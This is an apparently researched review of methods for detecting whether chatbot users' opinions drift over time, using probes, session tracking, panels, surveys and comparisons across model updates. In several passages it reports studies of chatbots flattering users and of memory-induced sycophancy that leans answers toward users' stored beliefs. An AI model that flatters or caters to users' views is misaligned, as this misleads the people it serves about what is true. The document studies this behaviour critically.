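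Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, tried to locate persuasion with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier whose input is the numbers inside a language model as it processes a text. They used a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and trained their probe on about 100 artificial conversations in which one party persuaded the other and about 100 in which the attempt failed. After each turn, the probe estimates the probability that persuasion has succeeded.

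The probe's score is how often it ranked a successful conversation above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a separate set of artificial conversations, it scored 1 at the second-last turn, which is about where the artificial characters made up their minds. It scored poorly at earlier turns, as one would expect if nobody had yet been persuaded.

The harder test used conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. These averaged 20 turns and included small talk and goodbyes, which were both uncommon in the training data. The probe did best at turns 8, 10 and 12, around the time people usually said whether they would give. It did poorly at the start and again towards the end, even though it then had the whole conversation to use. In one conversation, the estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the person refused to donate, then rose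 again when the two wished each other a nice day.

This is a serious flaw for work on chatbot logs, where many users finish by thanking the chatbot whether or not they agree with it. The test may also overstate how well the probe works. Most of the charity conversations had ended in success, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra unsuccessful ones, and a probe could get part of its score by distinguishing human writing from machine writing.

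Asking the same small model directly whether persuasion had succeeded gave similar results, with the best scores at about the same turns. The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation. A chatbot already computes the numbers a probe needs whenever it replies, so a company could run one on every conversation. But this kind of probe is trained to detect one party giving in to another who wants something. In the rent control conversation, the chatbot may have no particular goal, and the user's "maybe it works in some places" is a much smaller concession than agreeing to donate.

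## Following the same user across sessions

Some users may change their minds too slowly for any one conversation to show it. If the rent control user starts at −0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1 and moves 0.1 towards the chatbot's position each week, they will be in favour, at 0.4, after ten weeks. No session would contain a movement larger than 0.1, and on a five-point scale with steps of 0.5, most sessions would show none.

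Tracking users across sessions can reveal slow changes in stance, as well as changes that happen between sessions. Analyzing each conversation separately misses both because it uses the user's first stance in each conversation as the starting point. If last week's arguments shifted the user's view, that shift is already part of this week's starting point. Tracking can also reveal shifts that don't last, such as when a user says of rent control, "maybe it works in some places" today, but calls it a bad idea again next week.

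Analysts usually work with one conversation at a time for privacy reasons. *Who's in Charge?*, which used Clio, chose its risk factors partly because a model could identify them from a single transcript. It treats its counts of actual harm as likely lower bounds, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

Mitchell and colleagues, a team that includes several Google researchers, argued in August 2026 that this approach is inadequate. For example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be curious, but a user who mentions them ten times over ten weekly conversations may have a growing problem, even though the amount of text is similar. They want researchers to collect data over long periods, develop measures of how users change, and use those measures in training chatbots. Simulated users would avoid the privacy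 problem, but they become less realistic as their histories get longer.

The paper argues for measurement but reports no measurements. It also warns that people's goals change. By the tenth week, the rent control user may have bought a flat to rent out, which could change their view regardless of what the chatbot said.

### What tracking requires

To follow a person's stance across sessions, an analyst needs a stable identifier for that person, a question that comes up more than once, and a record of what the person said about it before. Few public logs include even the identifier. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) examined a version of WildChat with 4.7 million conversations and found that nearly 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation. Only 837 users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

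The researchers built a better collection by paying 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR's right of access and donate them. The histories contain 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, and the average participant had been active for 714 days. Participants had presumably written most of these messages before they heard of the study, so the study is unlikely to have affected what they typed.

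Even in this collection, the same question may rarely come up twice in one person's history. WildChat's users took political stances in 0.27% of conversations. At that rate, the collection would contain about 370 such conversations, little more than one per donor. The donors may state their views more often, but the rate would have to be many times higher for rent control to appear twice in many histories.

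### Comparing pairs of sessions

The simplest design compares two sessions in which the same user takes a position on the same question. For each pair, the analyst stores an account identifier, the question, and the date, user's stance, and chatbot's stance for each session.

*LiFT* (2026), a paper on using language models to analyse people's writing over time, uses a different labelling rule. The model reads a user's conversations in order and decides whether the last one contains evidence that their view changed. The conversations come from Change My View, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The rule counts concessions and explicit reconsideration as evidence, which suits a forum where people have a reason to announce a change of mind, but a chatbot user may start supporting rent control without mentioning that they used to oppose it. The rule also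 requires keeping the text of earlier conversations, not just the labels.

Both methods can give badly wrong results if people return to a subject because their view has changed. Suppose 1,000 users oppose rent control and 100 of them later come to support it. If 30% of those who changed mention it again, but only 5% of the others do, the log will contain 30 pairs with a change and 45 without. An analyst would conclude from these pairs that 40% of users changed their minds, when only 10% did. Dividing the 30 by all 1,000 users gives 3%, which is too low but safe to report as a minimum if the labels are right. The bias can also go the other way if people the chatbot convinced consider the matter settled and only the unconvinced keep arguing.

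Shared accounts cause a different error. If 5% of accounts belong to two people who disagree about rent control, and either is equally likely to be typing, half of the pairs from those accounts will show a change. That is 2.5% of all pairs, more than the 2% of users who really changed sides in the earlier labelling example. These false changes go in both directions about equally often, so subtracting the moves in one direction from the moves in the other cancels most of them.

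### Following a panel of users

A panel is a fixed group of users whom the analyst measures repeatedly. It requires the most sensitive record of the three designs, a dated series of stances for every account, but it makes slow movement much easier to distinguish from labelling error. If the errors are independent, the typical error in a user's estimated rate of change is

label error ÷ √(sum of squared distances between each date and the average date)

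If each label has an error of 0.4, the weekly change estimated from four weekly labels has an error of 0.4 ÷ √5, or about 0.18 a week, which would hide a movement of 0.1 a week. With ten weekly labels, the error falls to 0.4 ÷ √82.5, or about 0.04 a week.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied emotional conversations by following about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Software labelled each conversation for signs such as affectionate language and linked the labels to an internal user identifier. The study stored no conversation text. For the roughly half of users who were active on at least 14 days, the researchers fitted a straight line to each person's daily figures. Most users hardly changed, while small groups showed more or fewer of these signs over time.

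Users entered the panel on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode. If heavy use tends to coincide with emotional conversations, some of the declines may be regression to the mean after an unusually intense day. Phang and colleagues also could not tell whether the chatbot or events in users' lives caused the changes.

A panel for stances would be harder to build, because hardly anyone states a view on rent control on 14 different days. The analyst could combine topics and measure how far each user's views are from the chatbot's on whatever they discuss. But someone who moved towards the chatbot's view on blood pressure tablets and away from it on rent control might show no change overall.

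Panels also lose people over time. In a separate 28-day trial, Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 participants, but only 981 completed it. Nobody pays the users in ordinary logs to stay, and those who stay may be unusual from the start. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* found that WildChat users who phrased their first few prompts in more varied ways kept using the site for longer. If people who resent a chatbot's arguments tend to leave, a panel of those who remain will overstate how readily users move towards the chatbot's position.

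### Comparing population averages

Analysts can avoid following individuals by comparing averages over time. This is the best design for privacy because they need to store only the weekly share of stances for and against, say, rent control. Its main weakness is that the average can change as users join or leave, without anyone changing their mind. If 1,000 users are evenly split and 200 opponents leave, support rises from 50% to 62.5%.

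News can also affect many users at once, as the 2024 US election did in Zu's study. Comparing only people who used the chatbot in both periods would remove the effect of users joining and leaving, but the analyst would again need account identifiers, at least temporarily.

### Shuffling the order of sessions

Any apparent trend across sessions could be chance, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* uses a simple test for this. The study covers 7,955 WildChat users and 139,535 sessions, but most tests use only 2,032 people who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days. The researchers converted only the first prompt in each session into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured how far each prompt was from the user's most recent ones.

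The distances shrank as users gained experience. The researchers then randomly shuffled each user's sessions and recalculated the distances, repeating this 30 times. The shuffled sessions showed hardly any comparable trend, so the convergence depended on the order of the sessions.

The same test would be useful for stance drift because shuffling changes the order of a user's stances but keeps the stances and their labelling errors. Four different stances can occur in 24 orders, only one of which rises at every step. If 1,000 users each expressed four different stances in random order, about 42 would therefore appear to grow steadily more supportive of rent control. Finding 45 such users would be little evidence of drift, while 200 would be hard to explain by chance.

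Shuffling also reproduces regression to the mean, as long as the analyst shuffles before selecting users. In the earlier example, 18% of the users first labelled "against" seemed to move without changing their minds. The shuffled data would show the same rate, so the analyst would know not to count it as drift.

The shuffle also handles users who leave well, because the average for the twentieth session includes only people who had at least 20 sessions in both the real and shuffled data. But the test cannot identify the cause of a trend. The real order would still differ from the shuffled ones if rising rents gradually turned users in favour of rent control over a summer, or if the labeller made more mistakes on later messages.

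The convergence in the WildChat study was in how people phrased requests and what they asked for, not in their opinions. The researchers separated phrasing, such as "please" or "can you", from the task. Users settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions, although they kept bringing new tasks. They became more like their past selves but not more like each other, and the researchers did not measure whether they became more like the chatbot. A user could start every session with "explain in simple words" even if their view on rent control changed every month.

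Embeddings measure stance poorly, since "rent control works" and "rent control never works" share a subject and most of their words. An analyst who used the shuffling test would still need a stance labeller. They should also check for disruption when the chatbot changes, because the 246 users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again.

### When the chatbot remembers

Many chatbots now save notes about users and use those notes in later sessions. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where an answer should be neutral but leans towards the user's stored beliefs, such as their politics. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system can distinguish remembered beliefs that should guide an answer from those it should ignore or update.

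In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested memory using artificial conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view. They then asked GPT-5.2 moral questions and counted how often it gave the user's wrong answer to questions it had got right without any history. The rate was 5.7% when the model was given the whole earlier conversation, but 18% to 41% when it was given notes from one of three commercial memory systems. The main cause seems to be that the systems saved the user's claims without the context that corrected them. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate for one system, Mem0, fell from 42% to 7%.

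Memory could also lead a chatbot to cater to a view the user no longer holds. If the rent control user came round to the idea without saying so, the notes would still describe an opponent. The notes may also contain views the user never stated. Jain and colleagues had models infer participants' politics from two weeks of chat, and GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. Using such notes as the record of a user's earlier stances would be a mistake.

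*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reports a randomised trial of personalisation at Google DeepMind. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days discussing relationships with a chatbot. The control group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, the memory group's received a running summary of earlier sessions, and the survey group's received a profile based on a questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who started, about 10% dropped out, at similar rates in each group, and the analysis covers 992.

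Most of the changes occurred with or without personalisation. As the days passed, participants in all groups felt closer to the chatbot, rated it more competent and reported being more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made no significant difference to closeness. Both personalised groups were less willing to take advice after the first session, but the memory group's chatbot had no memories at that point, so the researchers suggest that its different instructions may be responsible. If users' stances shift after a company introduces memory, an analyst should likewise check whether the same shift occurred among people who used the chatbot as often without it.

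Memory seemed to make people reveal more. Personal disclosures increased in every group, but faster in the memory group, and memory particularly increased the sharing of opinions and personal experiences. The effect was small, but it matters for log analysis because users who state more opinions give the analyst more chances to find a change. To correct for this, the analyst can divide the number of changes by the number of times users stated a position on a question they had already taken a position on.

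The trial used assigned topics and did not measure whether participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's. Akbulut and colleagues note that a chatbot that was sycophantic as well as personalised could have stronger effects.

### Storing less about each user

A company can track users while storing less about their opinions. For example, the user's phone can keep the stances, compare them, and send the company only "towards", "away" or "no change". Mitchell and colleagues recommend related safeguards, including local differential privacy, which adds noise to data before it leaves the device.

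For example, each phone could have a three in four chance of reporting truthfully whether its user had moved towards the chatbot's stance, and otherwise give the opposite answer. The company could not be sure about any individual but could estimate the share of users who had moved. If 2% of 10,000 users had moved, the estimate would have a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points. With a million users, this would fall to about 0.09. The phone would also have to run the stance labeller, and a model small enough for that would probably make more mistakes. People who use the chatbot on several devices would need some way to combine their records.

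Another option is to store only the difference between stances. The company would keep the user's latest stance until they mentioned the subject again, add the change to a running total, and then replace the old stance with the new one. After four sessions, the total would be

(s1 − s0) + (s2 − s1) + (s3 − s2) = s3 − s0

Errors in the middle labels cancel out, so only those in the first and last labels remain. But the system must not round small changes down to zero. If it ignored any change below 0.3, ten weekly changes of 0.1 would add up to zero.

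A difference can also reveal the opinions behind it. On a scale from −1 to 1, a change of +2 can only mean that a firm opponent became a firm supporter. The company also still has to hold the user's latest stance until the next one arrives. Deleting it after, say, 90 days would protect the user, but the company would then miss changes in people who rarely raise the subject. An analyst also couldn't run the shuffling test on a running total, because the test requires every stance in the series.

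## Whether changed words mean a changed belief

To find out whether a user who writes "maybe it works in some places" has really changed their mind, researchers have to compare the message with something else, such as a survey answer, the user's answer to the same question two weeks later, or a choice that costs the user money. The available comparisons suggest that text reflects firm views fairly well but uncertain ones poorly. It is still unclear how often a change in someone's messages to a chatbot accompanies a change in their private answers, because the experiments best suited to testing this did not test it.

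### How words and beliefs come apart

The table leaves aside messages that the labeller simply misreads.

| What happens | What the log contains | Measured drift |
|---|---|---|
| The user is being polite | "Fair point" from someone who is unmoved | Too high |
| The user wants to end the argument | A concession, then a new subject | Too high |
| The user doesn't want to back down | Continued opposition from someone who is privately persuaded | Too low |
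| The user leaves and thinks it over | Only the opening stance, or nothing | Too low |
| The user is testing the chatbot | Positions the user doesn't hold | Either |
| The user adapts to an audience | The stance they expect a reader to approve of | Either |
| The user has no settled view | An answer made up on the spot | Either |

False concessions made out of politeness or impatience always go toward the other party's position. Unlike random labelling errors, they don't cancel out when an analyst counts moves in both directions.

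Users who adapt what they say to an audience can create the appearance of drift or hide a real change. A user who thinks that the chatbot, the company behind it or an employer might disapprove of their opinion may soften it halfway through the conversation, which looks like drift. If they soften it in their first message instead, any later change is harder to see because their stated opinion is already closer to the one they expect to be approved. Users with no settled view are even harder to classify. If someone first thinks about rent control when the chatbot brings it up, their answer will depend on the considerations fresh in their mind, including several the chatbot has just supplied. It is debatable whether this person had a belief to change.

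Silent changes could easily outnumber the false concessions. Zu found a user stance in only 11.6% of political conversations, so there are nearly eight conversations without a stance for each one with a stance. If users changed their minds in 1% of the conversations without a stance, the number of changes would equal nearly 8% of the conversations with one.

People can also concede a point and keep their overall view. *When Information Affects Attitudes* describes experiments in which a language model asked people about an issue and the belief most central to their attitude, then argued against either that belief or another relevant one. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, but attitudes changed more, and for longer, when the argument addressed the central belief. Someone who opposes rent control because it discourages building might therefore accept that it helps existing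 tenants and remain just as opposed. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations between language models, where a model could partly concede an argument while changing its rating of the main claim by less.

### Tweets and survey answers

Before chatbots were common, *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared people's tweets with their survey answers. Respondents to an American survey could volunteer their Twitter handles, and the researchers took 1,372 tweets about Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines from 1,129 of those who did. Two researchers judged whether each tweet's author was for, against or neutral, and a third settled disagreements.

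The labels recovered many of the clear positions. For example, people who said in the survey that they supported masks almost always got a "pro-mask" label. But hardly anyone who gave a neutral survey answer got a confident neutral label. This is a serious gap for work on drift, because a user who moves from opposition to indecision might still be labeled an opponent.

The labels also erred in a consistent direction. Among people who gave non-neutral survey answers, about 30% of those labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had answered "anti", and about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump had backed Trump. The 30% figure would be lower in a typical group of users, because the researchers chose similar numbers of supporters and opponents. Among survey respondents with Twitter handles, supporters outnumbered opponents about three to one on vaccines and more than four to one on masks. With those proportions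 and the same error rates, the 30% figure would be nearer 10%.

Some of these people had probably changed their minds. Many of the vaccine tweets came from people announcing that they had been vaccinated, months after saying in the survey that they didn't want to be. But changes of mind can't explain all the mismatches, because two survey answers from the same person agreed more often than a survey answer and a tweet did, however long the interval. Joseph and colleagues suggest that social norms also played a part, since the mismatches leaned liberal, as Twitter's users did at the time. They also suspect that people tweet about a subject only after making up their minds, which would make Twitter a bad place to look for individual changes of opinion.

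Chatbot logs may be better in this respect, because people talking to a chatbot have no followers to impress and are often thinking through a decision they haven't made yet. That is a reason to repeat the comparison with chatbot logs, but the result may not be better.

### Experiments with transcripts and ratings

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's reported beliefs through a conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side, and participants rated the claim again after each of its messages. The main comparison covers 171 people.

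The researchers grouped 84 participants by the pattern of their ratings. In one group, 44 people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 shifted sharply early on and then moved partway back, ending about 44 points closer. If users of ordinary chatbots follow the second pattern, a concession early in a conversation may reflect a shift that partly reverses by the end. An analyst who treats that concession as the user's final position, because the user did not mention the subject again, would then overstate the change.

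Moore and colleagues compared the ratings with GPT-5's rhetoric, not with what the participants wrote. The study therefore doesn't show whether a labeller could infer the ratings from the participants' messages. Moore and colleagues have published their data, so someone else could test this.

They also warn that asking people the same question repeatedly can change how they behave, perhaps by encouraging them to settle on an answer. A control group rated one claim while discussing something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats, and its ratings moved less. That suggests repeated asking alone did not cause the shifts, but the control group seems to have had only nine people, judging by the sizes of the other groups.

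*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 616 people in the UK. Participants rated on an 11-point scale whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, before and after speaking aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. A control group recorded a short statement of their views instead. Compared with that group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when GPT-4o was told to hold that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was told to hold the opposite one. With no assigned position, GPT-4o still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

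A language model coded the study's 452 transcripts for GPT-4o's techniques and flattery. Like Moore and colleagues, the researchers did not test whether the participants' words predicted the change in their ratings.

In their other results, participants' opinion ratings were much more reliable than their sense of being persuaded. The ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.94 in the control group, where no chatbot intervened. But participants rated GPT-4o about equally persuasive in all three versions, although the actual shifts differed. They also found it more persuasive when it flattered them, but flattery had no detectable link to opinion change. GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone, so there were few conversations without flattery to compare. A user who types "you've convinced me" may therefore be reporting how the conversation felt rather than a change of opinion.

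People also choose what to express in a survey. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have given answers they thought were socially acceptable or wanted by the researchers. People who already believed that feminism had gone too far may also have felt freer to say so after GPT-4o argued for that view. The researchers doubt that this affected their overall findings much, because the shift in that group was small. A survey answer is still better evidence of belief than a chat message, since the question is fixed and the person isn't in the middle of an argument.

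Actions can provide a check that doesn't rely on self-report. One experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured real donations to the charity Save the Children, and AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers. Donating is harder to explain as politeness than typing "good point", although people sometimes donate to end a conversation. Most opinions in chatbot logs aren't tied to an action that an analyst could observe.

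### When the chatbot asks

A chatbot can ask users for opinions they haven't volunteered. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot asked 83 people whether they agreed that economic growth helps environmental protection, once before a discussion of five to ten rounds and once afterwards. Before the discussion, 79 of them took a side. WildChat's users, who weren't asked for their opinions, took a stance in about one in twelve political conversations.

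| What the chatbot did | Participants | Changed their stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gave arguments for both sides | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Always disagreed with the participant | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Always agreed with the participant | 27 | 9 (33%) |

The last row matters most for log analysis. The chatbot agreed with these people throughout, so it gave them no opposing position to move towards, yet a third of them changed their answer. (Moving to "I am not sure" counted as a change.) If a third of people change their answer anyway, the chatbot's disagreement accounts for perhaps 26 of the 59 percentage points in the middle row. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the "disagreed" group's difference from the "agreed" group was not statistically significant, though its difference from the "both sides" group was.

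Asking a question can change the answer in several ways. Someone who is asked the same question twice may take the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Someone with no settled view may pick a side because the question requires one, then pick the other side ten minutes later. Being watched may also have affected these participants' answers, since they shared their screens with a member of the research team while they typed.

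A company surveying its users could reduce these problems by asking each person only once. It could randomly choose whether to ask before or after the chatbot's argument, then compare the two groups' average answers. This would measure the average change without prompting anyone to reconsider an earlier answer, but it wouldn't identify which users had changed.

The study also shows that agreeable language can increase without more opinion change. After talking to the chatbot, participants discussed the same topic with a research assistant who disagreed with them at first and gradually worked towards consensus. People whose chatbot had always agreed with them expressed agreement in 49% of these exchanges, compared with 39% for the "both sides" group and 31% for the "disagreed" group. But they had been about as likely as the "both sides" group to change their answer, so an analyst who treated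 more agreeable language as a sign of drift would have misread them.

### Users who don't argue back

People object less when they think they are talking to an AI. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that tried to change their minds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own view, and were more persuaded.

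Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI has fixed positions, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already think, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. The follow-up experiments support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer. But many chatbots change their positions easily, as the simulated debates in Brazilian Portuguese showed. Users who discover this may argue more, so silence could mean something different in a log from 2028 than in one from 2024.

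A user's silence is weak evidence about whether their belief changed. An analyst who treats a lack of objection as agreement will count people as agreeing when they disagreed but saw no point in saying so. The analyst may also miss the people whose beliefs changed most by assuming that users who conceded nothing were unaffected.

*EMBRACE* (2025) found that people tended to take positions later, or more neutrally, with a language model than with a person. If a user first states a stance after the chatbot has made its case, the log contains no earlier stance to compare it with, so any change before that message can't be detected.

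*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which an AI argued against 955 people's conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. Their confidence fell by similar amounts whether the researchers had described it as an AI tool or a human expert, so believing it was an AI didn't seem to make people easier to persuade. People may be reluctant to argue with an expert too, or factual evidence may matter more than who presents it. For log analysis, Tomaino's more useful finding is that people object less. That finding doesn't depend on AI being more persuasive in general.

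### Whether the change lasts

Any politeness toward the chatbot should wear off once the conversation ends, so someone who gives the same changed answer two weeks later, with no chatbot involved, is more likely to have changed their mind.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of them rated the acts again.

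| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No moral discussion | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts clearly lasted. Teng and colleagues also say they grew stronger, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

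Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern, because the chatbot always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle. The control ratings alone can't rule this out, since they started close to the middle, but the researchers report further analyses that do. Some participants may also have remembered their second rating and repeated it.

The change may be narrower than the paper's title suggests. Participants also rated how much punishment each act deserved, and those ratings changed inconsistently. They shifted modestly overall just after the conversation, but the shift was gone two weeks later. The researchers point out that the chatbot's instructions were to change judgements of immorality, not punishment, and that the two are separate kinds of judgement. But a deep change in someone's moral values would probably have affected both.

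Other evidence on whether persuasion lasts is mixed. In experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, chatbots moved people's preferences by a couple of percentage points, and Scientific American reports that many participants still felt persuaded a month later. But *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people's convictions tended to stay close to where they started, even after repeated conversations with AI.

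A change of stance that lasts is good evidence of a changed belief, but one that fades may still have been sincere, because people forget arguments and hear new ones. Persistence is also hard to check in logs because few users return to the same question. When they do, their requests can be more informative than their stated opinions. If the rent control user comes back a month later for help with a letter to the council supporting a cap, they probably do believe in the cap.

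### A study that would calibrate the logs

The most useful next step would be to survey consenting users before and after several months of ordinary chatbot use, then compare their answers with their logs. The first survey would cover dozens of questions. The second would repeat the ones each person had discussed with a chatbot, plus a similar number they hadn't. The undiscussed questions would show how much people's answers change without such discussion, and would make it harder for participants to guess what the study was about. A random subset of users would skip the first survey, so that researchers could check whether taking it affected what people typed or how they answered later.

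The labelling would have to be blind to the survey answers. A labeller who knew that a user's survey answer had moved towards supporting rent control could easily read "maybe" as a concession. The researchers should also finalise the labels before combining the logs with the survey answers.

The main difficulty would be finding enough relevant conversations. The 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Karnam and colleagues averaged about 20 conversations a month. A thousand similar users would produce about 58,000 conversations in three months. At WildChat's rates, around 1,900 of these would be political, but only about 160 would contain a political stance, spread over every subject. The study would need many more users, or users who often discuss politics or personal decisions with a chatbot. The political conversations without a stance would also be useful, because researchers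 could use the surveys to measure how often people changed their minds without saying so.

A cheaper option is to follow Joseph and colleagues by inviting members of an existing opinion survey to donate their chat histories. They would not have had the study in mind when they answered the survey or wrote the messages. However, the survey might not have covered the right subjects at the right times, and many people would refuse to donate. Only 14% of respondents in the Twitter study gave a handle, and chat histories are usually more private than tweets.

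Suppose the study found 1,000 users who had discussed a question with a chatbot that disagreed with them, with these invented results:

| | Survey answer moved towards the chatbot | Survey answer did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log shows movement towards it | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Log shows no such movement | 36 | 924 | 960 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Here 60% of the movements visible in the log match a change in the survey, but the log catches only 40% of the people whose survey answers changed. An analyst who found 2,000 movements in a much larger log could then estimate the number of users whose beliefs had changed:

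2,000 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 3,000

This works only if the users in the larger log resemble those in the study, and if the researchers have allowed for random changes in the survey answers. The study would also need many more than 40 visible movements, because with only 40, the 60% figure alone would have a typical error of about 8 percentage points.

Simulated users would be much cheaper than real ones, but they don't change their minds the way people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models with 391 people who had read short messages on three topics, and found that the models were poor substitutes for people. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary simulated users moved more when a persuader just kept repeating its position than when GPT-5 argued with them. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet,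 one simulated user's agreement rose from 3% to 92% after repetition alone but stayed at 3% after GPT-5's arguments.

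## Whether the chatbot caused the shift

Even if the rent control user really has changed their mind, a log alone can't show whether the chatbot caused it, because it doesn't record what the same person would have thought without the chatbot. The usual substitute is a comparison group of similar people who had a different conversation, or none. Random assignment is the best way to create such a group, but in ordinary logs people choose when to talk to a chatbot and what to ask it.

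Experiments can include comparison groups, which deployment logs lack. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) randomly assigned people to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Because the last group also chatted with an AI, chatting alone cannot explain a difference between that group and those who heard an AI's arguments. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested chatbots on Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. Its control group had also agreed to take part but did not talk to a chatbot, which matters because people willing to discuss their own rudeness may already be trying to behave better. The study found no statistically significant difference between the groups in later behaviour.

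### What else could have changed the user's mind

News is the most obvious rival explanation, since the 2024 election result took only days to change how US users of WildChat talked about politics. A rent strike or a new housing law could similarly change how users talk about rent control. News can also affect the chatbot if it searches the web, so the user and the chatbot may move towards the same position because both drew on the same story.

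Some users come to a chatbot because they are already changing their minds. Someone whose sister's rent has just gone up 30% may have been warming to rent control for weeks and want to talk it over. They end the conversation favouring it more than they did at the start, as they would have after talking to a friend. This is a real change of view, unlike regression to the mean, so better labelling won't remove it.

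Users also read other things between messages. If a user finds a newspaper article on their own and it convinces them, the chatbot did not cause the shift. If the chatbot recommended the article, the chatbot is part of the cause, but a log may not show whether the user opened the link.

Users' choice of questions is harder to deal with, because it affects what the chatbot says. Suppose 100 opponents of rent control are having doubts, and 60 of them will end up supporting it whatever the chatbot tells them. Forty-eight of those 60 ask for the case in favour, as do 8 of the other 40. The chatbot gives everyone what they ask for and changes nobody's mind. Yet 86% of the users who heard the case in favour become supporters, compared with 27% of the rest. An analyst who compared these groups would wrongly conclude that the chatbot's arguments were very effective.

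Looking only at changes within one short conversation rules out much of the influence of news and outside reading, but the shift may still come from the user's own thinking, which typing out a question may prompt.

### Before and after an update

If a company replaces a chatbot version that opposed rent control with one that supports it, an analyst can check whether users' stances shift at the same time. This assumes that without the update, stances would have followed their earlier trend.

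The analyst first needs the date when users received the new version, which may be later than the announcement. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of how response times affect users, dated changes to the chatbot platform compar:IA using its public source code. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial chatbots. A gradual rollout also makes the change harder to date, because the log mixes users of both versions for several weeks.

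An update can also change more than the chatbot's opinions. Faster or friendlier replies might keep people talking longer, giving them more chances to state a view. The publicity may bring in newcomers with different politics. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares reviews of Character.AI, a companion chatbot app, across app versions without following individual reviewers, so a fall in ratings could mean that existing users became unhappier or that different people wrote the reviews. Following the same accounts through an update would help separate these explanations, though some people will stop using the chatbot because of the update.

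The length of the comparison period also matters. A short period leaves less time for news to affect stances but contains fewer stances to measure. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which examines Reddit discussion around model releases, tested the effect of this choice by shortening its comparison periods. At 80% of the original length, the changes it measured had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original ones for every release. At 60%, the lowest correlation was 0.73. A drift study should report the same check and repeat its analysis on dates without an update. If a similar effect appears on many of those dates, the update probably didn't cause it.

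### Different versions at the same time

Companies often test a new version of a chatbot on a random share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. The best comparison available in a log is between these two groups, because news and other outside influences affect both equally. The comparison is valid only if chance alone decided who got which version and the version did not affect whose stances the analyst can see.

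The first assumption fails if users choose their own model. People who pay for a stronger model may differ from those who use the free one, and they may save their harder questions for the stronger model.

The second can fail even with perfect random assignment. Suppose each version talks to 10,000 people, half of whom support rent control, and nobody changes their mind. With the old version, 10% of users on each side state their view after hearing the chatbot's, so 50% of the stated views support rent control. The new version opposes rent control, which provokes 15% of supporters to argue back, while the share of opponents who state their view stays at 10%. The log now contains 750 supporters and 500 opponents, or 60% support, so the new version appears to have driven users away from its position.

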